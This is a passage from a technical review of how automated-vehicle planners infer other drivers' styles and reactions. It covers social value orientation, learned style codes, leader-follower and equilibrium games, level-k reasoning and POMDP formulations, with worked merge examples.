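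This is strong evidence against that model but weaker evidence against the whole approach. The model had only four features and planned a fifth of a second ahead, which is about six metres at highway speed. A longer horizon might have prevented many of the collisions. Still, Siebinga and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had checked such a model against natural driving before proposing it for a planner.

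### Social value orientation

None of the four features above gives any weight to what the other driver wants. Social value orientation, a measure from psychology, adds this as a single angle, *φ*. Psychologists estimate it by having people divide rewards between themselves and someone else. For a driver, it combines two rewards:

utility = cos *φ* × own reward + sin *φ* × the other driver's reward

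A driver at 0° is egoistic and counts only their own reward. A driver at 45° is prosocial and weights both drivers' rewards equally, and one at 90° is altruistic and counts only the other driver's. A competitive driver, at about −45°, gains from the other driver's loss. A driver at angle *φ* weights the other driver's reward tan *φ* times as much as their own, so a politeness of 0.5 in MOBIL corresponds to about 27°.

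Suppose that yielding has a payoff of −2 for the driver in the through lane and 3 for the merging car, and that not yielding has a payoff of 0 for both. The driver's utility from yielding is −2 cos *φ* + 3 sin *φ*, which is positive when tan *φ* is greater than 2/3, so the driver yields when *φ* exceeds about 34°.

With the noisily rational formula, this threshold becomes a gradual slope. At *β* = 1, a driver at 45° yields with probability 0.67 and a driver at 20° with probability 0.30, so a single yield multiplies the odds that the driver is at 45° rather than 20° by only 2.2. At *β* = 5, the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.014, and the same yield multiplies the odds by about 70. If developers set *β* too high, the car will therefore infer another driver's style too confidently from a single yield.

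### How much the angle improves predictions

Schwarting and colleagues used this angle to predict 92 merges from an on-ramp into congested traffic on US Highway 101. They learned the basic rewards from recordings of that highway by inverse reinforcement learning, then treated each merge as a game in which the two drivers respond to each other.

To estimate a driver's angle, the software predicts a path for each of several candidate angles and rates an angle as more likely the more closely its path matches the one the driver takes. A second version scores each angle by how close the observed path comes to the best possible one for a driver with that angle. The software repeats the estimate during the merge and uses the latest angle to predict what the driver will do next.

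The researchers compared four ways of predicting the drivers' positions:

| Prediction method | Mean squared position error, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Baseline: each driver plans alone and treats the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes | 1.000 |
| Game in which every driver is egoistic | 0.947 |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each merge | 0.821 |
| Game with a continuously updated angle | 0.753 |

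The study's main result, a 25% fall in prediction error, compares the last row with the first. The baseline in the first row lacks both the angle and the game, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the angle. The updated angle reduces the error by about 20% compared with the egoistic game, and by about 8% compared with the best fixed angle. These percentages are for squared error, and the 25% fall is about 13% when measured as distance.

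The gain from letting the angle change is further evidence that the angle reflects a driver's intent more than a lasting trait. The researchers also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of, and the difference was statistically significant. Circumstances may partly explain this, since the merging driver is running out of road, and the same person might look prosocial when driving in the through lane.

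The study also includes two simulations, in which the researchers set the true angle. In a merge, the other driver had an angle of 80°, close to pure altruism. The automated car's estimate was vague and inaccurate while the cars were far apart, quickly approached 80° as the car neared the end of its lane, and drifted away again after the merge. The researchers conclude that software can estimate the angle only while the two drivers strongly affect each other, but that is also when the car has the least time left to use the estimate.

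In the other simulation, the automated car had to turn left across oncoming traffic. Two egoistic drivers kept going, as the software predicted, and an altruistic one slowed down and opened a gap for the turn. The simulation shows how a planner could use the angle, but not how often real oncoming drivers behave like either type.

### Estimating the angle since 2019

Later researchers have mostly kept the angle and changed the calculation around it. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023), however, replaces the angle with four categories (altruistic, prosocial, egoistic and competitive) and combines these with seven ways of weighting headway, travel time and steady driving. Altruistic drivers ignore their own goals, so the weightings make no difference for them, and there are 22 driver types instead of 28. The software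 starts with equal probabilities for all 22 and updates them with Bayes' rule. It considers at most 225 paths for each vehicle to keep the sum over paths manageable.

They tested the predictions on 6,774 trajectories from highD. The average error stayed below 4 metres for forecasts of up to nine seconds, and observing a driver for longer reduced the worst errors and the spread. A four-metre error is less impressive than it sounds, because cars on these highways are fairly easy to predict. In Bhattacharyya and colleagues' highD scenes, assuming that every car held its speed gave an error of 2.4 metres after five seconds, although they measured error differently.

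Li and colleagues also had their software take the place of 75 human drivers who had merged in the recordings, and it merged successfully every time. But the surrounding cars replayed their recorded paths, so a driver who had made room for the original human also made room for the software, and nobody could speed up to keep it out. The test shows that the planner can find gaps in real traffic, but it gives little evidence of whether the planner correctly judges how people will respond to it.

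A different shortcut appears in work by Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving*, on whether a driver behind and to the left will yield during a lane change. They describe social value orientation as a stable personality trait, but calculate it from how far the two cars have just moved:

*φ* = arctan(distance moved by the automated car / distance moved by the other car)

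Two cars travelling at the same speed therefore give an angle of 45°, which counts the other driver as prosocial. If the automated car accelerates from 20 to 25 metres per second while the other car stays at 20, the angle rises to 51° and the other driver appears more prosocial. The formula also cannot classify anyone as competitive, because the researchers limit the angle to between 0° and 90°. The angle may still help to predict yielding, since their software combines it with the cars' relative distance, speed and acceleration. But because it is a ratio of speeds, a planner should not carry it over to the next encounter as a trait of the driver.

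*SocialTraj* (Zhou, Peng and Ma, 2025) returns to inverse reinforcement learning. It estimates an angle for each surrounding driver from recent motion, giving more weight to the moments that seem most revealing. It then passes the angle and the automated car's own planned path to a diffusion model, a kind of neural network that turns random noise into realistic trajectories step by step. On US and German highway recordings, its predictions were better than those of earlier methods, partly because it updates the angle. The method assumes that the angle stays constant during a short interaction, but Schwarting and colleagues' results cast doubt on this.

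By 2026, researchers had applied the idea beyond merging. In *A social-aware game-theoretic decision-making model for autonomous vehicle considering interaction styles*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate other drivers' "social interaction styles" in real time during left turns at intersections without signals. They derived the style parameter from recordings of real driving but, like many others in this line of work, tested the resulting decisions in simulation.

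### When several preferences fit the same path

Different preferences can produce the same motion, a problem that affects all these methods and that better algorithms cannot fully solve. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons. First, a driver who is indifferent between all outcomes could follow any path, so indifference is consistent with whatever motion is observed. Second, multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which path is best. Third, two drivers who want quite different things may agree on the best path.

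The noisily rational formula largely rules out indifference as an explanation for a driver's behavior, because an indifferent driver would take every path equally often. The rescaling problem remains, because the formula can't separate *β* from the size of the weights. Drivers with different preferences can also behave the same way, and this ambiguity does the most harm on the road.

In Li and colleagues' model, a driver who slows by one metre per second near the on-ramp and opens a gap could be prosocial or egoistic. A prosocial driver would prefer to hold a steady speed but wants to help, while an egoistic driver cares only about headway and dislikes having a car so close in front. The two behave differently when helping would reduce their headway. For example, the prosocial driver might clear the way by moving into a tighter gap in the next lane, but the egoistic driver would not.

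The software may also be wrong about the situation. Suppose a truck is close behind the driver in the through lane, so braking is riskier and yielding reduces the driver's reward by 4 units instead of 2. The threshold for yielding rises from 34° to 53°, and a prosocial driver at 45° keeps going. If the automated car cannot see the truck, it assumes a reduction of 2 and concludes that the driver's angle is probably below 34°. A driver who hasn't noticed the merging car would similarly look selfish. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* describes a general risk that the learned reward can include the effects of whatever the model leaves out, such as the person's beliefs and constraints.

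The software still has to settle on an answer, and its designers partly decide which one. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), different algorithms use different principles to choose among the rewards that fit the data. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, include a penalty on the square of the angle in their basic formula. When the evidence is weak, this penalty pulls the estimate towards 0°, so the software treats the driver as selfish by default. That default comes from the formula rather than the driver's behavior, though it is probably safer than assuming altruism for a car about to merge.

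If two sets of preferences predict the same motion for the next three seconds in the same traffic, the planner can use either. But their predictions may differ when conditions change, and handling new conditions was the main reason for estimating preferences. Watching the same person in sufficiently varied conditions would help to show which set is right, but in a merge the car usually sees a stranger in one situation. Even longer observation may not reveal a single stable set of weights. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that people drive differently before, at and after the point where a merging lane joins, and suggests modelling this with several reward functions.

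### Learned style codes

Researchers can avoid choosing features and rewards by training a neural network to learn a description of each driver. An encoder compresses a stretch of driving into a short list of numbers, often called a latent code. A policy, which is a network that chooses actions, then receives the code along with the current traffic situation. Researchers don't specify what the numbers mean, and the encoder learns to keep whatever information helps with the training task.

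In *Simultaneous Policy Learning and Latent State Inference for Imitating Driver Behavior*, Morton and Kochenderfer (2017) trained an encoder and a policy together. The encoder turned 50 time steps of driving into two numbers, which the policy used to predict the driver's acceleration and turning. Training rewarded accurate predictions, with a small penalty that kept the distribution of these numbers close to a standard bell curve so that researchers could later draw new "drivers" from it.

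The data came from a simulated oval track with 33 cars, each controlled by the IDM and MOBIL. The drivers belonged to four classes: passive, aggressive, "tailgaters" who were slow but followed closely, and "speeders" who were fast but kept their distance. The encoder was not given these labels, yet its codes fell into four largely separate groups. The method predicted speed better than two networks without a style code, especially several seconds ahead, though it was not better on every measure. When the researchers changed the code by hand, the simulated car's behaviour changed to match. It settled at about 10 metres per second with a passive code and close to 30 with a speeder's code.

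The drivers were unusually easy to tell apart because aggressive drivers had a time gap of 0.25 seconds and passive ones 1.75 seconds. To plot the four groups, Morton and Kochenderfer also used simulations in which every car on the track belonged to the same class, so that no aggressive driver would get stuck behind a passive one, as often happens on a real highway.

In *Learning to Navigate Intersections with Unsupervised Driver Trait Inference*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2021) argued that predicting one action at a time tends to make the encoder store short-lived facts, such as the current acceleration. They instead trained the encoder to help a second network reconstruct the driver's whole trajectory, which requires information that stays useful throughout. The encoder's only inputs were how far each car had travelled and its distance from the car ahead.

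They used about 696,000 simulated trajectories of conservative and aggressive drivers at a T-intersection. A simple classifier identified the driver's type from the new two-number code 98.08% of the time, compared with 60.22% for a code learned by Morton and Kochenderfer's method. The remaining ambiguous cases included very short trajectories and drivers whose following distance was between those of the two types.

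Liu and colleagues then trained an automated car to turn into this traffic using the codes. Across 500 test cases in each of three traffic mixes, its success rate was on average within 2% of the rate for a car given every driver's true type. A rival method did worse, even though its classifier was 96% accurate, because its policy was trained with the true types but tested with the classifier's guesses. A policy trained on imperfect estimates can learn how much weight to give them. However, conservative drivers in this simulation always yielded to a car that moved in front of them, and aggressive ones always ignored it and crashed. Real drivers are rarely so consistent, and Liu and colleagues left tests on real trajectories to future work.

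More recent methods differ mainly in how they train the encoder. *Discrete Contrastive Learning for Diffusion Policies in Autonomous Driving* (2025) trains it to give similar codes to two pieces of the same trajectory and dissimilar codes to different trajectories. *Quantifying and Modeling Driving Styles in Trajectory Forecasting* (2025) classifies the driver's style and the road context separately before combining them in a forecast. In 2026, several groups used codes for the automated car's own style, so that it could drive the way its passenger likes. In one version of Qiu and colleagues' planner, the code is 64 numbers that a network computes from the car's recent position, heading, speed and acceleration. This is much easier than estimating the style of a stranger in the next lane, because an automated car has complete records of its own motion.

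### Recording the road instead of the driver

Two segments of one trajectory share a driver, but they also share a car, a road and traffic, so an encoder can match them without learning anything about the driver. Many studies would not detect this problem. According to *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior* (2026), researchers who build encodings of behaviour usually test whether the encodings improve control or prediction, and seldom test whether they identify who was acting.

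Some measurements are clearly worse than others in this respect. *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares 16 "drivers" and calculates how much of the variation in each measurement depends on who is driving. The share is 46% for sideways jerk (how abruptly the sideways acceleration changes) but only 0.5% for average speed, which depends almost entirely on the road and traffic. Fifteen of the drivers are planning programs and one is a human reference. Programs probably drive more consistently than people do, so the 46% figure may not hold for human drivers. The near-zero figure for speed is a reason for caution, because speed is the easiest thing for another car to measure.

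*Driving Like Yourself* (2026) controls for the situation by comparing styles within the same kind of scene, and finds that learned codes differ less within a style than between styles. For the most thorough test, *DriveDNA*, Wang, Li and Zhou (2026) collected 975 hours of everyday driving by 465 people in 115 vehicle models, recorded by devices on the drivers' own windshields. In one task, the software receives a few minutes of someone's driving and must determine whether a recording from a different trip is of the same driver.

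They scored the answers from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). Learned codes reached 0.935 for drivers the software had not trained on, and conventional summary statistics reached 0.707. The researchers then compared only recordings that matched in vehicle model, type of driving, speed range and, where it applied, following distance. The conventional statistics fell close to guessing, so they had apparently captured mostly the car and the conditions. The learned codes still carried information about the driver.

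Software given only the forward video identified drivers about as well as the learned codes did, but largely by recognising their routes. Such software can easily identify a commuter from the buildings they pass every morning, without any information about how they drive.

DriveDNA is good evidence that people have recognisable driving styles that software can learn, but it is less encouraging about learning a driver's style during the merge. The software had between one and ten minutes of each person's earlier driving, recorded from inside that person's own car. When an automated car is on an on-ramp, its sensors can observe a stranger's car only from the outside, for perhaps ten seconds.

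## Predicting how other drivers react to the automated car

What the driver in the next lane will do depends partly on what the automated car does, so the car cannot predict it from even an exact description of that driver. Many planners leave out this dependence. They forecast where each vehicle will go, treat the forecasts as fixed, and then look for a path that avoids all the vehicles. According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), nearly every pre-2010 study of robots moving among people used this approach, which roboticists call predict-then-act.

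Predict-then-act works well in light traffic. If the nearest car is 100 metres back, its driver hardly needs to react to a merge, so a crude forecast is good enough. The method has problems when no gap is long enough unless another driver makes room.

### The freezing robot problem

Suppose the traffic in the next lane is moving at 10 metres per second with 12 metres between bumpers. The automated car is 5 metres long and its planner requires 4 metres clear at each end, so it needs a gap of 13 metres. If every driver holds a steady speed, no gap will be long enough, and the car waits at the end of its lane. The forecast may be accurate if the car waits. But a driver who slowed by 1 metre per second for one second would open the missing metre, and many drivers would do that for a car that had begun to move over. The planner doesn't account for this because it fixed the other drivers' paths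 in advance.

Uncertainty makes the problem worse. If the forecast position of each neighbouring car could be wrong by 2 metres, the planner needs a gap of 17 metres instead of 13.

Trautman and Krause (2010) described the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner finds every forward path unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive moves. Trautman and Krause argued that the individual forecasts and their uncertainty contribute little to the problem, so improving the forecasts would not solve it. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) summarises the argument that even a robot given everyone's exact path would freeze if its software had no model of how people and robots cooperate to avoid each other.

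Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the idea in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* by sending a robot through a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Their software first forecasts the robot's path and each person's path separately. It then assigns a low probability to any combination of paths in which two come too close. In the more probable combinations, the people and the robot each give way a little. The robot takes the first step of its own path in the most probable combination, then repeats the calculation.

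Over 488 runs, a planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best version of this software. A planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles failed once the crowd exceeded 0.55 people per square metre, whereas the cooperative software did about as well as a human operator at densities near 1 person per square metre. A member of the team stayed within a few metres of the robot throughout, which the researchers think probably influenced the crowd. People in a cafeteria can also sidestep a slow robot easily, while a driver who makes room on a highway has to brake in front of other traffic.

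### The leader-follower model

For cars, one influential remedy makes the other driver's reaction part of the planner's optimisation problem. Let *c* be the automated car's plan and *d* the other driver's plan. Each pair of plans gives the automated car a reward *A*(*c*, *d*) and the driver a reward *D*(*c*, *d*). The planner assumes that the driver will see *c* and respond in the way that is best for the driver:

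reply(*c*) = the *d* that maximises *D*(*c*, *d*)

It then chooses its own plan with that reply in mind:

chosen plan = the *c* that maximises *A*(*c*, reply(*c*))

Economists call this a Stackelberg game. The automated car is the leader because it commits first, and the human driver is the follower.

In the merge, the automated car can move over or wait, and the driver can yield or keep going. The table gives invented rewards for each pair of actions, with the automated car's reward first.

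| | Driver yields | Driver keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Car moves over** | 3, −2 | −100, −100 |
| **Car waits** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

If the car moves over, the driver's best reply is to yield, since losing 2 is better than losing 100. If the car waits, the driver's best reply is to keep going. The planner therefore compares 3 for moving over with 0 for waiting, and moves over. It does so even for a completely selfish driver, because such a driver still doesn't want a crash, so driving style hardly matters once the car has committed to the move.

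Real plans are continuous, so the planner makes small adjustments to *c*, how far the automated car intrudes. Each adjustment changes the car's reward both directly and indirectly, by changing how the other driver responds. Suppose the driver chooses how hard to brake, *d*, to minimise *d*² + (*c* − *d*)², where the first term is discomfort and the second is crowding. The driver's best response is *d* = *c*/2, so the planner expects half a unit of extra braking for every extra unit of intrusion. The planner can therefore use the car's steering to indirectly control the other driver's braking.

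Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner of this kind. They used inverse reinforcement learning to learn the driver's reward from simulator driving, then held it fixed. The planner computes a plan for a short period, carries out the first step and plans again. The short horizon matters because the method assumes the driver can anticipate the car's whole plan. In their lane-change example, a planner that treats the human as a moving obstacle merges behind the human's car, while one that predicts the human will brake merges ahead of it.

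The researchers also tested whether people reacted as predicted. Ten licensed drivers used a steering wheel and pedals in a two-dimensional simulator, and the automated car got an extra reward for producing a particular reaction. In one scenario, the reward was for making the person slow down, and the car learned to merge in front of them. In another, it straddled two lanes to make the person move left or right. In a third, it backed up slightly at an intersection so that the person would go first. People reacted in the intended direction in all three scenarios, and the differences from a car without the extra reward were statistically significant, though people slowed less neatly than the model predicted.

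The study is good evidence that a car can provoke a reaction its designers have chosen. It is much weaker evidence that the car can safely rely on that reaction, because the average across drivers can shift as intended even if a few drivers don't react. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later overview of this research, describes the aim as influencing people towards safer outcomes, but the study measured speed, lane position and who crossed first rather than safety. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) reported that the method is more efficient than treating people as moving obstacles. It also extended the method to probing, in which the car makes a move partly to learn another driver's type or intent from the reaction.

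### Simultaneous equilibrium

The leader-follower model assumes that the car moves first. If neither side commits first, the usual model is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans that neither side would want to change alone:

*c* maximises *A*(*c*, *d*) with *d* held fixed, and
*d* maximises *D*(*c*, *d*) with *c* held fixed.

The merge has two such pairs. In one, the car moves over and the driver yields. In the other, the car waits and the driver keeps going. There is a third equilibrium, in which both choose at random and the car moves over 2% of the time. All three satisfy the equations, so solving them doesn't settle the question of who goes first.

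Software often searches for an equilibrium by improving each side's plan in turn until neither changes. In the merge, the result depends on the starting guess, so an engineer who picks that guess unintentionally decides who goes first. If the starting guess is that the driver will keep going, the car's best plan is to wait, and the driver's best reply is to keep going. If the guess is that the driver will yield, the same search ends with the car moving over.

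Sadigh and colleagues prefer the leader-follower model partly because of this ambiguity. They also doubt that people solve games while driving, and solving the full game takes too much computation.

Traffic rules can sometimes determine which equilibrium drivers reach. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019) assigns the leader's role partly by right of way. If earlier rules do not settle who leads, the vehicle on the right does. If that does not settle it either, a vehicle going straight leads one that is turning. But if four cars arrive together from four directions, each has another car on its right and waits for it. According to the paper, circular patterns like this can end in deadlock for human drivers as well as automated cars.

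### When the driver does not follow

A leader-follower planner cuts in because it expects the other driver to adapt. Suppose the driver reacts to the merging car with probability *s* and otherwise keeps going. The basic leader-follower planner sets *s* to 1. With the rewards in the table, moving over has an expected reward of 3*s* − 100(1 − *s*), which is better than waiting only if *s* is above 97.1%. If one driver in twenty is looking at a phone and doesn't react, *s* is 95%, the expected reward is −2.15, and the car should wait.

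Modeling the driver as noisily rational, with the formula used in inverse reinforcement learning, does not solve this, because the formula makes serious mistakes extremely rare. In the example, the driver's reward is 98 lower for failing to yield than for yielding, so at *β* = 1 the predicted probability of failing to yield is below one in 10⁴². A distracted driver fails to yield however serious the consequences. To make the planner wait, the designers would have to lower *β* to about 0.036, and the model would then predict that drivers slow down for no reason 48% of the time. A separate "has not seen the car" driver type describes the danger better than general randomness does.

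The other failure happens when an attentive driver also expects to lead. The car and the driver then each assume that the other will give way, which leads to the worst outcome in the table. In an early example from 2016, one of Google's test cars hit a bus after predicting that the bus would let it in.

*Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) objected that the leader-follower planner reverses the mistake of the older predict-then-act planners, which treat the human's path as unchangeable. The leader-follower planner assumes that the human treats the car's path as unchangeable. It also requires the human to know that path in advance, which is hardly realistic beyond a very short horizon.

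Their alternative splits the problem in two. A strategic planner looks 5 seconds ahead in half-second steps, using a simplified description of the two vehicles. At each step the human sees only the car's current action and responds with some randomness, and both sides can change course at the next step. The car is still a leader, but it commits itself for half a second at a time. The software works backwards from the end of the 5 seconds to calculate how good each situation is for the car, and stores the results in a table covering up to about 227,000 situations. A tactical planner then works out the detailed motion for the next half second by maximising

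reward over the next half second + stored value of the situation at the end of it.

In simulation, when the car started behind the human in the next lane, it overtook but never merged using the tactical planner alone, while with the combined planner it overtook and merged ahead. When it started behind the human in the same lane, the car using the tactical planner abandoned the attempt and braked. With the combined planner it overtook, briefly exceeding its own target speed by almost 5 metres per second. A more detailed version first drove up close behind the human to press them to change lanes, and went around only if they stayed put. The mathematics allows this tailgating unless the designers include a penalty for it.

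The most useful result came when Fisac and colleagues restored the term for the driver's changing response, which the combined planner leaves out. With that term restored, the car tried to merge before it had finished overtaking and hit the other vehicle. They also extended the tactical planner's horizon from half a second to 2 seconds to test whether it only needed to look further ahead, but it still failed to overtake. Behind a driver who held a steady 24 metres per second, it had to brake abruptly because at every step it predicted that the driver would speed up out of its way.

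These tests support the criticism of leader-follower planning more strongly than they support the planner proposed to replace it. In every test of the combined planner, the "human" was a program that accurately predicted the car's next half second, so Fisac and colleagues never tried the planner on a driver who had not noticed the car. The method also handles only one other driver, since the computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. The car's behavior also depended on the designers' confidence in the driver model, expressed as a rationality parameter. The car overtook when the parameter was 1 and stayed behind when it was below 0.3.

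### Estimating who expects to lead

If drivers differ in whether they expect to lead, the car can estimate this as it would any other hidden fact about them. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) defines leader and follower roles that either driver can hold. A follower picks the plan with the best worst-case outcome across all the actions the other driver might take. A leader assumes the other driver is a follower and plans accordingly.

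In the merge, an automated car acting as a follower waits because moving over risks a penalty of 100. A driver in the through lane who acts as a follower yields to avoid the same penalty. When both are followers, the car waits beside a driver who has slowed down for it, and both lose time. They collide if both act as leaders and neither gives way.

*Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) treats the other drivers' roles as uncertain and updates the probability of each role with Bayes' rule as their cars move. The planner compares 162 possible paths for the merging car, including ones that start a lane change and then abandon it. It searches for the best path that keeps the probability of an unsafe outcome below a limit the designers set. This partly addresses both failures, because a driver who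 keeps going soon looks like a leader, and the merging car can return to its lane. However, a distracted driver also looks like a leader, and may behave differently after looking up.

The planner merged successfully in 97.5% of tests with recorded traffic from US Highway 101. The other cars replayed their recorded paths, as they did in Li and colleagues' later test with German recordings, so the result shows little about how drivers would have reacted to the automated car.

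Liu, Wan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* that a car still waits and yields more than it needs to when it estimates roles in a separate game for each pair of vehicles. A single game with everyone nearby is too slow to solve, so their software first works out who affects whom and then includes only a limited number of road users as players. They tested it in simulated intersection crossings.

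### Level-k reasoning

Another family of models assumes that people think a limited number of steps ahead. A level-0 driver doesn't consider how others will respond. A level-1 driver chooses the best reply to a level-0 driver, a level-2 driver the best reply to a level-1 driver, and so on. If level-0 drivers carry on as though the other car were not there, the merge works out as follows:

| Level | Driver in the through lane | Merging car |
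|---|---|---|
| 0 | Keeps going | Moves over |
| 1 | Yields | Waits |
| 2 | Keeps going | Moves over |
| 3 | Yields | Waits |

A level-1 driver yields because they expect a level-0 merging car, which would move over regardless of what they do. A level-2 driver expects a level-1 merging car, which would wait, so they keep going. The driver's choice alternates with each added level of reasoning, so more reasoning does not make a driver steadily more cooperative or more aggressive.

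Li and colleagues mention earlier work that estimates a driver's level during the encounter. In principle, the software can treat each level as a driver type, update the probability of each type with Bayes' rule and plan the best response. In this merge, a driver who slows down is probably at level 1 or 3, and one who keeps going is probably at level 0 or 2. Levels 1 and 3 both yield, so the car can't tell them apart, but it can respond to both in the same way.

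The estimated level is meaningful only relative to the designers' guess about how a level-0 driver, who is not thinking about anyone else, behaves. If they instead assume that such a driver brakes whenever another car comes near, a level-0 driver yields, a level-1 merging car moves over, and the behavior at every higher level that builds on that assumption changes too. The levels also do not easily account for a driver who expects to be let in out of habit, because people usually do let them in, rather than by reasoning about the other driver.

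### How drivers adapt to being influenced

All these models can stop predicting a driver correctly as the driver learns how automated cars behave. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) had people meet a leader-follower car 36 times in simulated highway, intersection and roundabout scenes. Forty-five people took part online, watching the start of each encounter and choosing whether to yield or pass. Another ten drove with a steering wheel. They first practised until they consistently reached expert-level scores, so that later improvement would not just reflect getting used to the simulator.

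The car influenced people at first but then lost much of its effect. By the end, the online participants passed it significantly more often on the highway and at the intersection. At the roundabout, they had rarely yielded from the start, perhaps because they thought they had priority. The ten drivers got significantly further along the road in all three settings by their last encounter.

This experiment was a harsh test because the researchers rewarded the car for slowing people down and rewarded people for making progress. Drivers have less reason to resist a car that is only trying to merge. But the experiment may resemble real roads in one respect, because thousands of cars running the same software behave alike, so a local driver can learn how they behave from many different vehicles.

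Sagheb and colleagues propose that the planner should also predict how its behaviour will change the driver's future strategy. In a further study, 20 people met each of three versions of the car 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. The version that planned for adaptation kept slowing people down or crossing ahead of them, while the ordinary leader-follower car lost its influence, with or without random noise added to its movements. Continued influence was a success by the researchers' measure, although the people in the study got less far. In their related experiment, a drone kept people yielding by switching unpredictably between bold and cautious crossings, which made its goals harder to work out. Such unpredictability could be a drawback on a road, where other drivers' safety depends in large part on being able to predict the automated car.

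### Predicting everyone together

Neural networks can learn from recordings how road users affect one another, without a designer deciding who leads. The important choice is whether the network predicts road users separately or together. Suppose the merging car goes first in half of all recorded merges like this one, and the through driver goes first in the other half. Separate forecasts give each driver a 50% chance of going first. Multiplying those chances gives a 25% chance that both go first and collide, and a 25% chance that both wait. A joint forecast assigns probabilities to combinations of what the two drivers do, so it can give 50% to each of the two recorded outcomes and almost nothing to the others. The cafeteria robot used the same principle, but with a hand-written rule against close paths instead of a trained network.

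Some networks that model interaction are not joint in this sense. Li and colleagues trained one to imitate their own model of driver behaviour, mainly so that it would run fast enough in the car. It models the automated car's interaction with each of the other drivers separately, which keeps the computation manageable in heavy traffic.

Joint forecasts can also cause a planner to overestimate its influence on other drivers. Suppose that in 100 recorded merges, 70 through drivers made room and 30 did not, and the human mergers moved over only when they saw room. The through driver yielded in every recorded case where the merging car moved over, so the network predicts a probability close to 100% that the driver will yield if it does. The recordings don't show what the other 30 drivers would have done if someone had cut in on them. If none of them would have reacted in time, drivers would yield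 to a car that always moves over in only 70% of merges, far below the 97.1% it needs.

The network has learned that one car moving over and another yielding go together, and the planner treats the first as the cause of the second. This repeats the leader-follower mistake of assuming that people will adapt, but it is harder to find because no engineer wrote the assumption down. Simulations in which drivers replay their recorded paths cannot reveal it. To measure the effect, developers need data from cars that moved over whether or not the other driver had already made room, and collecting such data on public roads is dangerous.

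### What operators disclose

Operators of automated cars publish much less than researchers do about predicting other drivers' reactions. The shared decoder in Waymo's 2025 outline makes it possible for the forecasts and the car's own trajectory to depend on each other. Tesla and Wayve describe similar designs.

Waymo's outline does not describe a step that sorts drivers by style, and a jointly trained system would not need one. Morton and Kochenderfer's encoder separated four kinds of simulated driver without receiving their labels, and a much larger network could respond to a driver's habits in the same way. An outline of components is not enough to show whether Waymo's network does this. A shared decoder is also not enough to show how strongly the forecast for another driver depends on the move the automated car is considering. To find out, an outsider would need two sets of forecasts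 for the same scene, one with the car moving over and one with it waiting, and a record of what drivers then did.

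## Choosing a move before the other driver's type is known

An automated car in a merge has to choose its first move before it knows whether the other driver will make room. It can plan for the most likely type of driver, look for one plan that works for every type, or make a small move and decide the rest after seeing how the driver reacts. These approaches can lead to very different results even when the car starts with the same belief about the driver.

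### What edging over is worth

Take the merge in which the driver slowed slightly and the car's belief that the driver would yield rose to 0.875. Suppose that merging at once costs nothing if the driver yields and 100 if the driver keeps going, while waiting to merge behind costs 5 either way. (All these costs are invented.) The expected cost of merging at once is

0.875 × 0 + 0.125 × 100 = 12.5

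so waiting is the better of the two.

The car can also edge over. It drifts towards the lane marking, watches the driver for a moment, and then either completes the merge or drops back. Suppose this costs 1 if the driver yields, because the merge takes a little longer, and 6 if the driver keeps going and the car has to abort. If the car always reads the reaction correctly, the expected cost is

0.875 × 1 + 0.125 × 6 = 1.625

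A planner that plans only for the most likely type, a yielding driver, merges at once and incurs an average penalty of 12.5. A planner that averages the penalties over both types, but ignores what the driver's reaction will reveal, waits because waiting has a penalty of 5, compared with 12.5 for merging. If a planner uses its full belief about the driver's type and also accounts for what the reaction will reveal, it edges over and incurs a penalty of about 1.6.

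This advantage depends on the car reading the reaction correctly. If it mistakes a fraction *m* of non-yielding drivers for yielding ones, it completes the merge in front of them at a cost of 100, and the expected cost of edging over rises to 1.625 + 11.75*m*. Waiting becomes the better choice once the car misreads about 29% of non-yielding drivers. Dropping back for a driver who was yielding has a much lower cost, and the car could make that mistake with 77% of yielding drivers before waiting became the better choice.

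If the car can read the other driver's response perfectly, edging over has the lowest expected loss for any belief between 20% and about 98.9%. Earlier, the car counted one slowing as ten observations and reached a belief above 99.99%. At that belief, the expected loss from merging at once is below 0.01, compared with about 1 for edging over, so the car merges immediately. If the true probability is 87.5%, the expected loss from merging at once is actually 12.5, and the car has skipped the small move that could have revealed its mistake.

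### The driver's type as a hidden state

The general mathematical form of this problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It describes a series of decisions by someone who cannot see everything that matters. For a car among human drivers, it has these parts:

- The state *s* contains the position and speed of every vehicle, together with each driver's type.
- The actions *a* are the moves open to the automated car, such as braking or starting a lane change.
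- The transition model gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that earlier history adds nothing once the current state is known.
- The observation model gives the probability of what the sensors report in each state, which never includes a driver's type.
- The reward scores each step, and a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards.

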